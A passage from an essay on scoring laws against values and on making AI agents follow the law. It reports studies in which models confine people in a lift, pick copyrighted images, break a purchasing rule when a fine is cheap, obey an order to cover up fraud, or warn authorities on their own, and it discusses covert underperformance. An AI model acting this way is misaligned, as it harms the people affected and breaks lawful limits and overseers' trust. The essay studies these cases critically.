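They had carried out only part of this. In the fuller paper on their program, Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues translate Madrid's criteria into s(LAW) and benchmark the result. The comparison with Ceuta and Melilla was still only a plan. The 2023 account gives no formula for educational equality, no scores and no winner, although its conclusion mentions being able to automate the measurement.

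The researchers describe three uses for such a system. It could apply a rule, for instance by awarding places or advising parents which school is most likely to accept their child if they list it first. They concede that applying a rule leaves little room to promote a value. They suggest the system could break ties in favour of equality, but that would be illegal in Madrid, because the rules there already prescribe how to break ties.

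It could also compare rules, which would help a school choose the criterion left to its discretion. The result may depend on how officials read vague words. For example, one region's rules could be better if officials read "force majeure" generously and worse if they read it strictly, and s(LAW) could show both results.

The most ambitious use is to generate a rule. A legislator would leave the points blank and the program would fill them in. If instructed only to maximise equality, the program might give low income 60 of the 100 points, so it would also need the national cap of 30%.

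A fair comparison would have to apply both sets of rules to the same families. Comparing real admissions in Madrid with those in Melilla would partly measure the differences between the cities. Even with the same families, one set of rules might do better in a large city with many schools and the other in a small one.

### Which measure of equality?

The main objection to all these scores is that people disagree about the formula. The two village taxes show how much the choice of formula can matter. The Palma ratio, one of the alternatives Osman lists, divides the income of the richest tenth by that of the poorest 40%.

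| | Gini index | Palma ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.450 | 4.00 |
| Rule A, from the rich household to the middle ones | **0.390** | 3.00 |
| Rule B, from the middle households to the poor ones | 0.405 | **2.67** |

A lower score is better on both measures, but they rank the taxes differently. The Gini index covers gaps between all households, and Rule A closes many of them even though it does nothing for the four poor households. The Palma ratio leaves out the middle households. Neither measure is wrong, so a council that adopts the Gini index because it is the best known is still making a political choice.

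An average can also hide harm to a small group. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2024) simulates a tanker that carries water to four villages during a drought. It scores equity as 1 minus the Gini index of water per person. If the smallest village, with 25 of the 2,335 inhabitants, had no water and everyone else had equal amounts, the score would still be 0.989 out of 1. The paper therefore lets designers set a minimum score for every moment as well as a target for the average, but this would protect the smallest village only if the minimum were above 0.989. A legal right to a certain number of litres per person would protect it much better.

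Defenders of measurement can reply that a council voting for Rule A because it "reduces inequality" is already relying on some idea of inequality, even without a formula. Writing that idea as a formula lets others see and criticise it. This argument is persuasive as long as the council publishes the formula and chooses it before seeing the results. Otherwise, the council could try several formulas and report the one that favours its bill.

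Measures of inequality can also agree. If the poorest tenth, the poorest fifth, and so on up the scale all have at least as large a share of income under one rule as under another, no standard measure will rank that rule as less equal. Under Rule A, the poorest 40% have 10% of the village's income and the poorest 90% have 70%. Under Rule B, the figures are 15% and 60%. Neither rule gives the larger share at both points, so the choice of measure matters. An analyst can check in a minute whether one rule gives at least as large a share at every point, and should do so before reporting a single score.

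### Values as reasons in a legal argument

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different method that needs no forecasts. It scores a norm by the act the norm regulates. A duty promotes a value if, judged by that value, performing the act is good and omitting it is bad, and a prohibition promotes the value if the reverse is true. This is closer to how discrimination law works. But someone has to enter a judgement of every act, and the program cannot be used to find out whether a well-meant duty has bad effects.

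Lawyers usually treat values as reasons for preferring one argument to another. Value-based argumentation, which the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon developed in the early 2000s, turns this into a formal method. Each argument promotes a value, and some arguments attack others. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Two judges who rank the values differently can therefore accept the same facts and arguments and still reach opposite results. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, examined 57 articles on reasoning with values and found that authors often do not define "value".

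The standard examples are old cases about wild animals, which Donald Berman and Carole Hafner introduced to the field in 1993. In each case, one person was trying to catch animals, and somebody else interfered before the first person had caught them.

| Case | What happened | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| *Keeble v Hickeringill* (England, 1707) | Keeble made a living by luring ducks to his own pond. Hickeringill fired guns to scare them away. | Keeble |
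| *Pierson v Post* (New York, 1805) | Post was chasing a fox with hounds on open land. Pierson killed it and took it. | Pierson |
| *Young v Hitchens* (England, 1844) | Young had almost closed his net around a shoal of fish at sea. Hitchens went in through the gap and caught them. | Hitchens |

Post could argue that a hunter who is close behind a fox should own it, because that rule encourages people to kill pests. Pierson could attack that argument by saying that only capture makes someone an owner, because a clear rule prevents quarrels. The majority ranked certainty above killing pests, so the attack succeeded and Post lost. The dissenting judge cared more about getting rid of foxes.

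Keeble had not caught his ducks either, but he was earning a living on his own land, and the court put his livelihood ahead of certainty. Young lost even though he was also earning a living. One explanation is that a livelihood outweighs certainty only on the hunter's own land. Another is that it does so anywhere, unless the rival is also earning a living, as Hitchens was.

Both explanations fit all three cases, but they differ on new ones. If a tourist on a jet ski scares the fish out of a half-closed net, the fisherman loses under the first explanation and wins under the second. Past judgments can leave a ranking of values unsettled, just as past admissions leave a school's weights unsettled. The fisherman's lawyer would argue for the second explanation, and a judge would have to justify choosing one over the other.

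Christoph Benzmüller, David Fuenmayor and Bertram Lomfeld have formalised *Pierson v Post* and a later New York dispute over an escaped parrot in LogiKEy, a framework for testing legal and ethical theories by computer. Its lowest layer defines the logic, the middle layer holds general legal knowledge, including the values and how they relate, and the top layer holds the facts of a case. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, tests whether the ruling follows from the assumptions and whether those assumptions contradict one another.

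This catches gaps that a human reader would fill without noticing, such as the unstated premise that a parrot is a pet and not a wild animal. But the computer verifies only that the ruling follows from the ranking of values, so it could also prove the dissent from the opposite ranking.

Argumentation suits a court, which has two parties and one set of facts. A legislature can't use argumentation to work out how many households a tax will help, or by how much, but it can try to estimate both with a simulation.

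### What a court or legislature could do with a score

American courts have faced a similar question in cases about gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Experts offered several measures of how unfair a map was. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot decide such claims, partly because choosing between ideas of electoral fairness is a political question. A year earlier, Pennsylvania's highest court had struck down a map under the state's constitution. The evidence included hundreds of maps that a computer had drawn using traditional criteria, such as keeping districts compact and towns together. The real map differed greatly from these.

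The Pennsylvania approach is more promising for value scores, because the court had criteria for a lawful map and used the simulation as evidence that the challenged map departed from them. A Spanish judge could likewise use a simulation of school admissions as evidence in the proportionality test. The other side would need access to the program to run it with its own assumptions. But the judge could not annul a lawful table just because another scores 0.05 higher.

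A legislature has more freedom. The British Treasury already publishes, with its Budgets, estimates of how tax and spending changes affect households at different income levels. A parliament could ask for similar estimates for school admissions or benefits, preferably with several measures side by side and separate figures for small groups. Members could then vote for the option with the lower equality score because they care more about keeping siblings together, and voters could see that they had made that choice.

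Scores might also show when a law has stopped fitting the people it governs. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) define an equilibrium as a state in which a community's norms align with its members' values, so that people can follow both. The equilibrium can break down when members join or leave, or when circumstances change, such as when a pandemic ends but a vaccination requirement remains. The paper is a research agenda without results, and it lists the measurements that are still missing, such as a good metric to distinguish people who obey a rule because they believe in it from people who fear the penalty.

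Ajmeri and colleagues propose monitoring for patterns of people breaking or contesting a norm, as one sign of trouble. The American transplant network saw such a pattern when organisations kept offering lungs to patients who were not next on the list. The pattern did not show whether the weights or the organisations were wrong.

Ajmeri and colleagues propose restoring equilibrium both by revising norms and by prompting people to reflect on their values. The second remedy needs care if the norm is a law, because a government that measured its success by how well citizens' values matched its laws could improve the result by changing those values instead of the laws. The researchers also note that some disobedience may be desirable.

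## Can language models be made to follow the law?

A language model can read a statute without anyone translating it into code first. Models now also buy supplies, build websites and write to customers, and they can break the law while doing so. Researchers in legal alignment try to prevent this by designing models to follow the law.

### Three uses of law

Kolt and colleagues describe three pathways. In the most direct one, a model treats legal rules as rules for its own conduct. For example, an agent building a website would check the licence for every picture, as a careful human designer would, even if copyright law places no duties on the agent.

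Developers can also borrow the methods lawyers use to interpret unclear rules. Suppose a model's standing instructions tell it to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to use public information to identify who runs an anonymous social media account. The model could compare the request with similar cases and consider the instruction's purpose, as a judge does with a vague statute.

Finally, developers can pattern AI systems on legal institutions. A broker, for example, must stay within the authority a client has given, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when instructions are unclear. A developer could design an AI assistant that handles money to follow the same rules.

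The main argument for legal alignment is that law has democratic legitimacy. This is a good reason to have models follow legal rules, but a much weaker reason to have them borrow a judge's methods, because a model that skilfully interprets its developer's constitution is still following rules that a company wrote. Law also has practical advantages. Courts have tested its rules in real disputes, and when a parliament amends a statute, the standard changes without any decision by the developer, although someone still has to make sure the model has the new text.

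### An advertising agent in two countries

Suppose a drug company in New Jersey uses an AI agent to write online advertisements for a prescription migraine medicine, aimed at readers in the United States and Germany. American law lets companies advertise prescription medicines to the public if they disclose the main risks, but EU law forbids such advertising. Kolt and colleagues list five design decisions, and each affects what the agent may write.

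| Decision | Options | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The law of the company, the server or the reader | If the agent follows American law everywhere, its German ads are illegal |
| Areas of law | Drug advertising alone, or also consumer protection, copyright and privacy | An ad with all the right warnings uses a stolen photograph |
| Interpretive method | By the wording or by the purpose | The agent finds a wording that evades the ban |
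| Assurance level | A low error rate or a formal guarantee | With 10,000 ads a month, an error rate of 0.1% means ten illegal ones |
| Enforcement | A filter that blocks ads, or penalties for the company | The filter misses a disguised ad, or the fine comes after patients have read it |

It is sensible to apply the law of the reader's location here, because both laws exist to protect readers. Following the stricter law everywhere would be simpler, but it would deny Americans information that their own law allows them to have. The same approach to political speech would impose the most restrictive country's rules on readers everywhere.

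The choice of interpretive method matters if the company asks for a German ad that says "Migraine? Ask your doctor about new treatments" without naming a medicine. EU law exempts information about diseases only if it makes no reference, "even indirect", to medicines. An agent that reads "indirect" narrowly could argue that "treatments" include physiotherapy. One that considers the purpose would notice that the company is paying for the ad because it sells one of those treatments. The second reading is safer because the CJEU held in 2022 that advertising can fall under the rules without naming a particular medicine.

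The company can use a simple program to formally guarantee that no ad shown in Germany contains the medicine's name. The rule also covers indirect references to the medicine, which no program can be guaranteed to catch, so the agent should send doubtful ads to a lawyer.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings should refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for order it. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and obey the law only when breaking it would probably get the user caught.

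In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) worry most about governments. A human official may refuse an illegal order, while an agent designed only for loyalty would carry it out. Penalties after the event are also weak here, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state. They therefore want governments to verify that agents obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before entrusting them with power.

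Market pressure may not lead companies to build AI systems that follow the law, since some customers would prefer a system that breaks the law for them. In 1994, the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents without credible means of making them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that society has not rejected such agents.

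The proposal would place legal duties on the agents themselves without making them legal persons. A legal person has both rights and duties, but the law can assign them separately. Small children, for example, have many rights and few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest treating AI agents as "legal actors" with duties but no rights of their own. They acknowledge that slavery is the historical precedent for this and reject it as a model.

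A legal duty gives courts a standard for judging an AI agent's conduct, even though the agent owns nothing and cannot go to prison. An employer is normally liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee acted wrongfully, so applying that rule to an AI agent requires a way to determine whether the agent did. The proposal also relies on rules for people, such as penalties for those who use henchmen and a requirement to prove, before deploying an agent in government, that it follows the law.

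*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, under which human agents keep their own duty to obey the law whatever their principal wants. An accountant who falsifies the books cannot escape responsibility by saying the boss ordered it.

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to prioritize central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, rather than obey every law perfectly. They would consider letting an agent run some legal risk. In a discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version of the proposal, a critic objected that an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This holds only if developers can reliably make an AI follow those preferences, and it doesn't help when the user wants to commit fraud.

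Many details remain open. More than forty scholars discussed the research agenda at a workshop in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

### Interpreting a model's principles like a statute

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to operate an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A passenger had told the model that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. Later, under the same rules, it interpreted "harm" differently and released them, reasoning that further confinement might do more harm than good.

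To measure such disagreement, the researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into rules and had five open-weight models judge whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations. That share was over 85% for a rule about equality and another about desiring only humanity's benefit.

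It takes only one model disagreeing to break unanimity. If each model departed from the common view only 13% of the time, independently of the others, about half the conversations would lack consensus. The models may therefore agree more than these figures suggest, but if a developer uses one of them to train another model, what that model learns still depends on which one the developer picks.

He and colleagues tried two remedies from law. For the five most disputed rules, they told all the models to use the same interpretive strategy, such as reading the rule narrowly or broadly. They tested twelve strategies on 5,000 conversations. Disagreement usually fell, though many strategies reduced it for some rules and only a few did for others.

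The other remedy was to have a model rewrite unclear rules. The researchers measured the judges' disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly.

| Original rule, shortened | Revised rule, shortened | Disagreement before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 and 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 and 0.096 |
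| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 and 0.033 |

Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning, but a lawyer would see one in the first rule. The revision dropped the duty to speak out against torture, which removed much of the disagreement between judges. A cake recipe does not discourage torture, so judges may well disagree about whether it complies with the original rule, but it complies with the revision because it plainly does not promote torture either.

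A single model, instructed in twelve different ways, also played all the judges in this experiment, so the near-zero scores do not show that different models would agree. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent readings can still differ from what the rule-maker intended. Developers can rewrite their own principles but not a statute, so only the interpretive strategies are available for legal rules.

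### Knowing the law and following it

Tests of legal knowledge score a model's answers to questions. O'Keefe and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules correctly 82.2% of the time. A newer kind of test gives an agent a task and checks whether it stays within the law.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) asked agents to choose a picture for a website, a piece of merchandise or a presentation. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain and half were copyrighted stock photographs. The two kinds looked alike, but the agent could open a file that gave each picture's copyright status. The researchers tested 11 models and 176 people. The table shows how often some of them chose a copyrighted picture for the website.

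| Instruction | People | Claude 4.5 Opus | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 35.7% | 38.3% | 49.6% |
| Respect copyright | 0% | 10.8% | 24.2% |
| Hurry | 33.3% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 46.7% | 19.6% | 64.6% |

An agent picking at random would choose a copyrighted picture half the time. Without a reminder, Llama-4-Scout did no better than this, and Claude did only somewhat better. The improvement after a reminder shows that the models could follow the rule but often did not try to. Researchers examined 100 violations, and in about 45 of them the agent never opened the copyright information.

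All the proprietary models were more careful when told not to worry about licences than when told nothing, perhaps because the instruction mentioned licences. The open-weight models became less careful. The figures for people are rough because each combination of task and instruction had only about fifteen participants.

In some other violations, the agent read the copyright notice but assumed that the client had already bought a licence. That assumption has some basis, because companies do buy stock photographs and a copyright notice doesn't show whether the client has done so, but a careful designer would still ask. An agent can also choose a lawful picture by luck, which is why *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) proposes checking the steps an agent took as well as its final result.

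Reminding a model of the law does not always make it more likely to comply. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 harmless-looking requests in six areas of EU law, including data protection, discrimination and consumer protection. Each request could be met lawfully or unlawfully. The models acted lawfully in 38.1% to 55.3% of the trials that counted. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, but giving it the relevant legal text and an instruction to comply made little difference.

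One likely reason is that the copyright agent only had to read a label, whereas the agents in the EU test had to recognise that an ordinary request contained a legal problem. The EU results are also less certain because they exclude trials in which a model did not use the necessary tool, and in the worst category only about 30% of trials remained.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether models follow a rule when obeying it costs money. Twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of printer toner. State law required an environmental certificate for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with a certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800.

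When the instructions said that the law "requires" certification and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, though five models still complied every time. Breaking the rule also saved $2,400, so it was profitable on average when an audit was unlikely. Similarly, a 2000 study of Israeli day-care centres found that more parents picked their children up late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

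Demands from managers, pressure from employees and news of what other firms did also caused many violations. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. These averages seem to include versions whose instructions described the rule as optional, so not every uncertified purchase would have been illegal. Neither standard alignment benchmarks nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply, so a company has to test the model it plans to use.

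In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule it broke in its stated reasoning, so ignorance was rarely the cause. This at least helps an auditor who reads the reasoning.

Some models also obey orders to commit serious crimes. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested models in a scenario where a chief executive instructs an agent to help cover up fraud and violence. In ten runs each, Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always obeyed, Grok-4 obeyed in half, and Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 refused. Nova 2 sometimes stated in its reasoning that it was committing a crime. This was a single scenario, but differences in legal knowledge cannot easily explain why some models always obeyed and others never did.

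Better legal knowledge would also not help an agent that is wrong about the facts. Suppose a security firm tells an agent to attack a simulated network, but a configuration error has connected the agent to a real company's computers. Attacking a computer is lawful if the owner has agreed to a test, but this company has not, so the agent can know the law on hacking perfectly and still break it. To follow the law, an agent would have to stop and ask when the evidence contradicts the description of the situation in its instructions. An agent that puts finishing the task first, as models often did in these tests, would probably carry on.

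### Why proponents call law a lower bound

The law does not cover every harm. For example, a chatbot that flatters a lonely person into talking to it all evening may break no law. Kolt and colleagues therefore call legal alignment a "lower bound", meaning that obeying the law is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be safe and ethical. Developers would have to add other values, such as concern for users' long-term health.

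This picture works well when the other values only require more than the law does, but not when the law is unjust. Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority with little political power. If a model chose which laws to obey, its developer would in effect gain a veto over legislation.

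One possible response is to test national laws against international human rights. This would settle the extreme cases, but courts often disagree about what those rights require. O'Keefe and colleagues' focus on core laws helps more. Nearly every country forbids murder, theft and fraud, so this focus also reduces the problem of laws differing between countries. A model that followed every local law would have to enforce China's limits on political speech, which lack democratic legitimacy.

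Another objection is that many laws depend on intent. A seller who gives a wrong price by mistake does not commit fraud, and nobody knows whether an AI agent can intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues dispute the claim that AI systems cannot have mental states, and argue that courts could look for something that plays the same role as intent. For example, an agent's records might show that it found the correct price before quoting the wrong one. Developers have an easier task than courts because they can train an agent not to contradict its records without first deciding whether it has intentions.

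Lawmakers also write many rules expecting that people will sometimes break them. Few people would want a car that refused to go slightly over the speed limit on the way to an emergency room. Proponents can allow for this by exempting minor rules or permitting some legal risk. But a tolerance that is harmless for one driver may not be harmless for a million cars running the same software. Scale can also make lawful conduct harmful. People have a right to file complaints with a city council, but an agent that files 100,000 a day could paralyse it. Kolt and colleagues accept that the law may have to change to deal with such cases.

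An agent could also obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Kolt and colleagues suggest training models to adopt what Hart called the internal point of view, accepting the law as a standard for one's own conduct. The purchasing assistants did the opposite when they weighed the fine against the savings. It is unclear how a developer could verify that a model had accepted the law, since a model that had only learned what its testers reward might behave the same way.

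Law could become a weaker limit on AI systems if they help to write and interpret it, because they would then shape the rules they must follow. Keeping people in charge of important legal decisions would reduce this risk, but only if those people do more than approve what a model drafts.

### When law and values conflict

Suppose Madrid's education authority used an agent to apply its points table, and training had given the agent a strong preference for equal access. The agent might rate the four points for a family connection with the school as unfair. It should still apply them, but it may tell the authority about its objection. If it quietly moved a child up the list, it would take the decision away from the body with the legal power to make it.

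A user might ask for a message to a grieving parent that is legal but cruel. A model can decline to write it, since no law obliges it to help and the user remains free to write the message. It should refuse openly, and preferably before the work starts. Pretending to help while deliberately doing the job badly would deceive the user, and refusing halfway through could harm people who were relying on the work, as the US defence department feared in its dispute with Anthropic.

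When obeying a rule would cause harm, an agent should first check whether the law already has an exception. Suppose an agent manages a clinic's medical records, and an emergency doctor elsewhere asks about the allergies of an unconscious patient, who has not consented to sharing them. An agent that knew only the general rule about consent would refuse, but the GDPR allows the use of health data to protect the life of someone who cannot consent. Once the agent has checked that the doctor is genuine, sharing the information is lawful and right. Many legal systems also have a general defence of necessity for people who break a rule to prevent a greater harm.

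If the law has no exception, the agent should alert a person with the authority to decide. If nobody can answer in time, it is usually safer for the agent to refuse to do something harmful than to break the law on its own initiative. Other people can still act after a refusal, but an illegal act based on a mistake may be impossible to undo. An agent can make such a mistake while trying to protect people, as GPT-4 did when it locked the couple in the lift.

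The same caution applies to reporting crimes. In the cover-up test, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities. A human employee who did this might deserve praise, but an agent that misreads the situation could accuse an innocent person. For now, an agent should refuse to take part in the crime and report it only through channels that people have set up for agents to use.

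Under this rule, an agent will sometimes stand by when a decent person would have broken the law to help. That drawback seems worth accepting while models still act on assumptions they have not checked, as many did in the copyright test.
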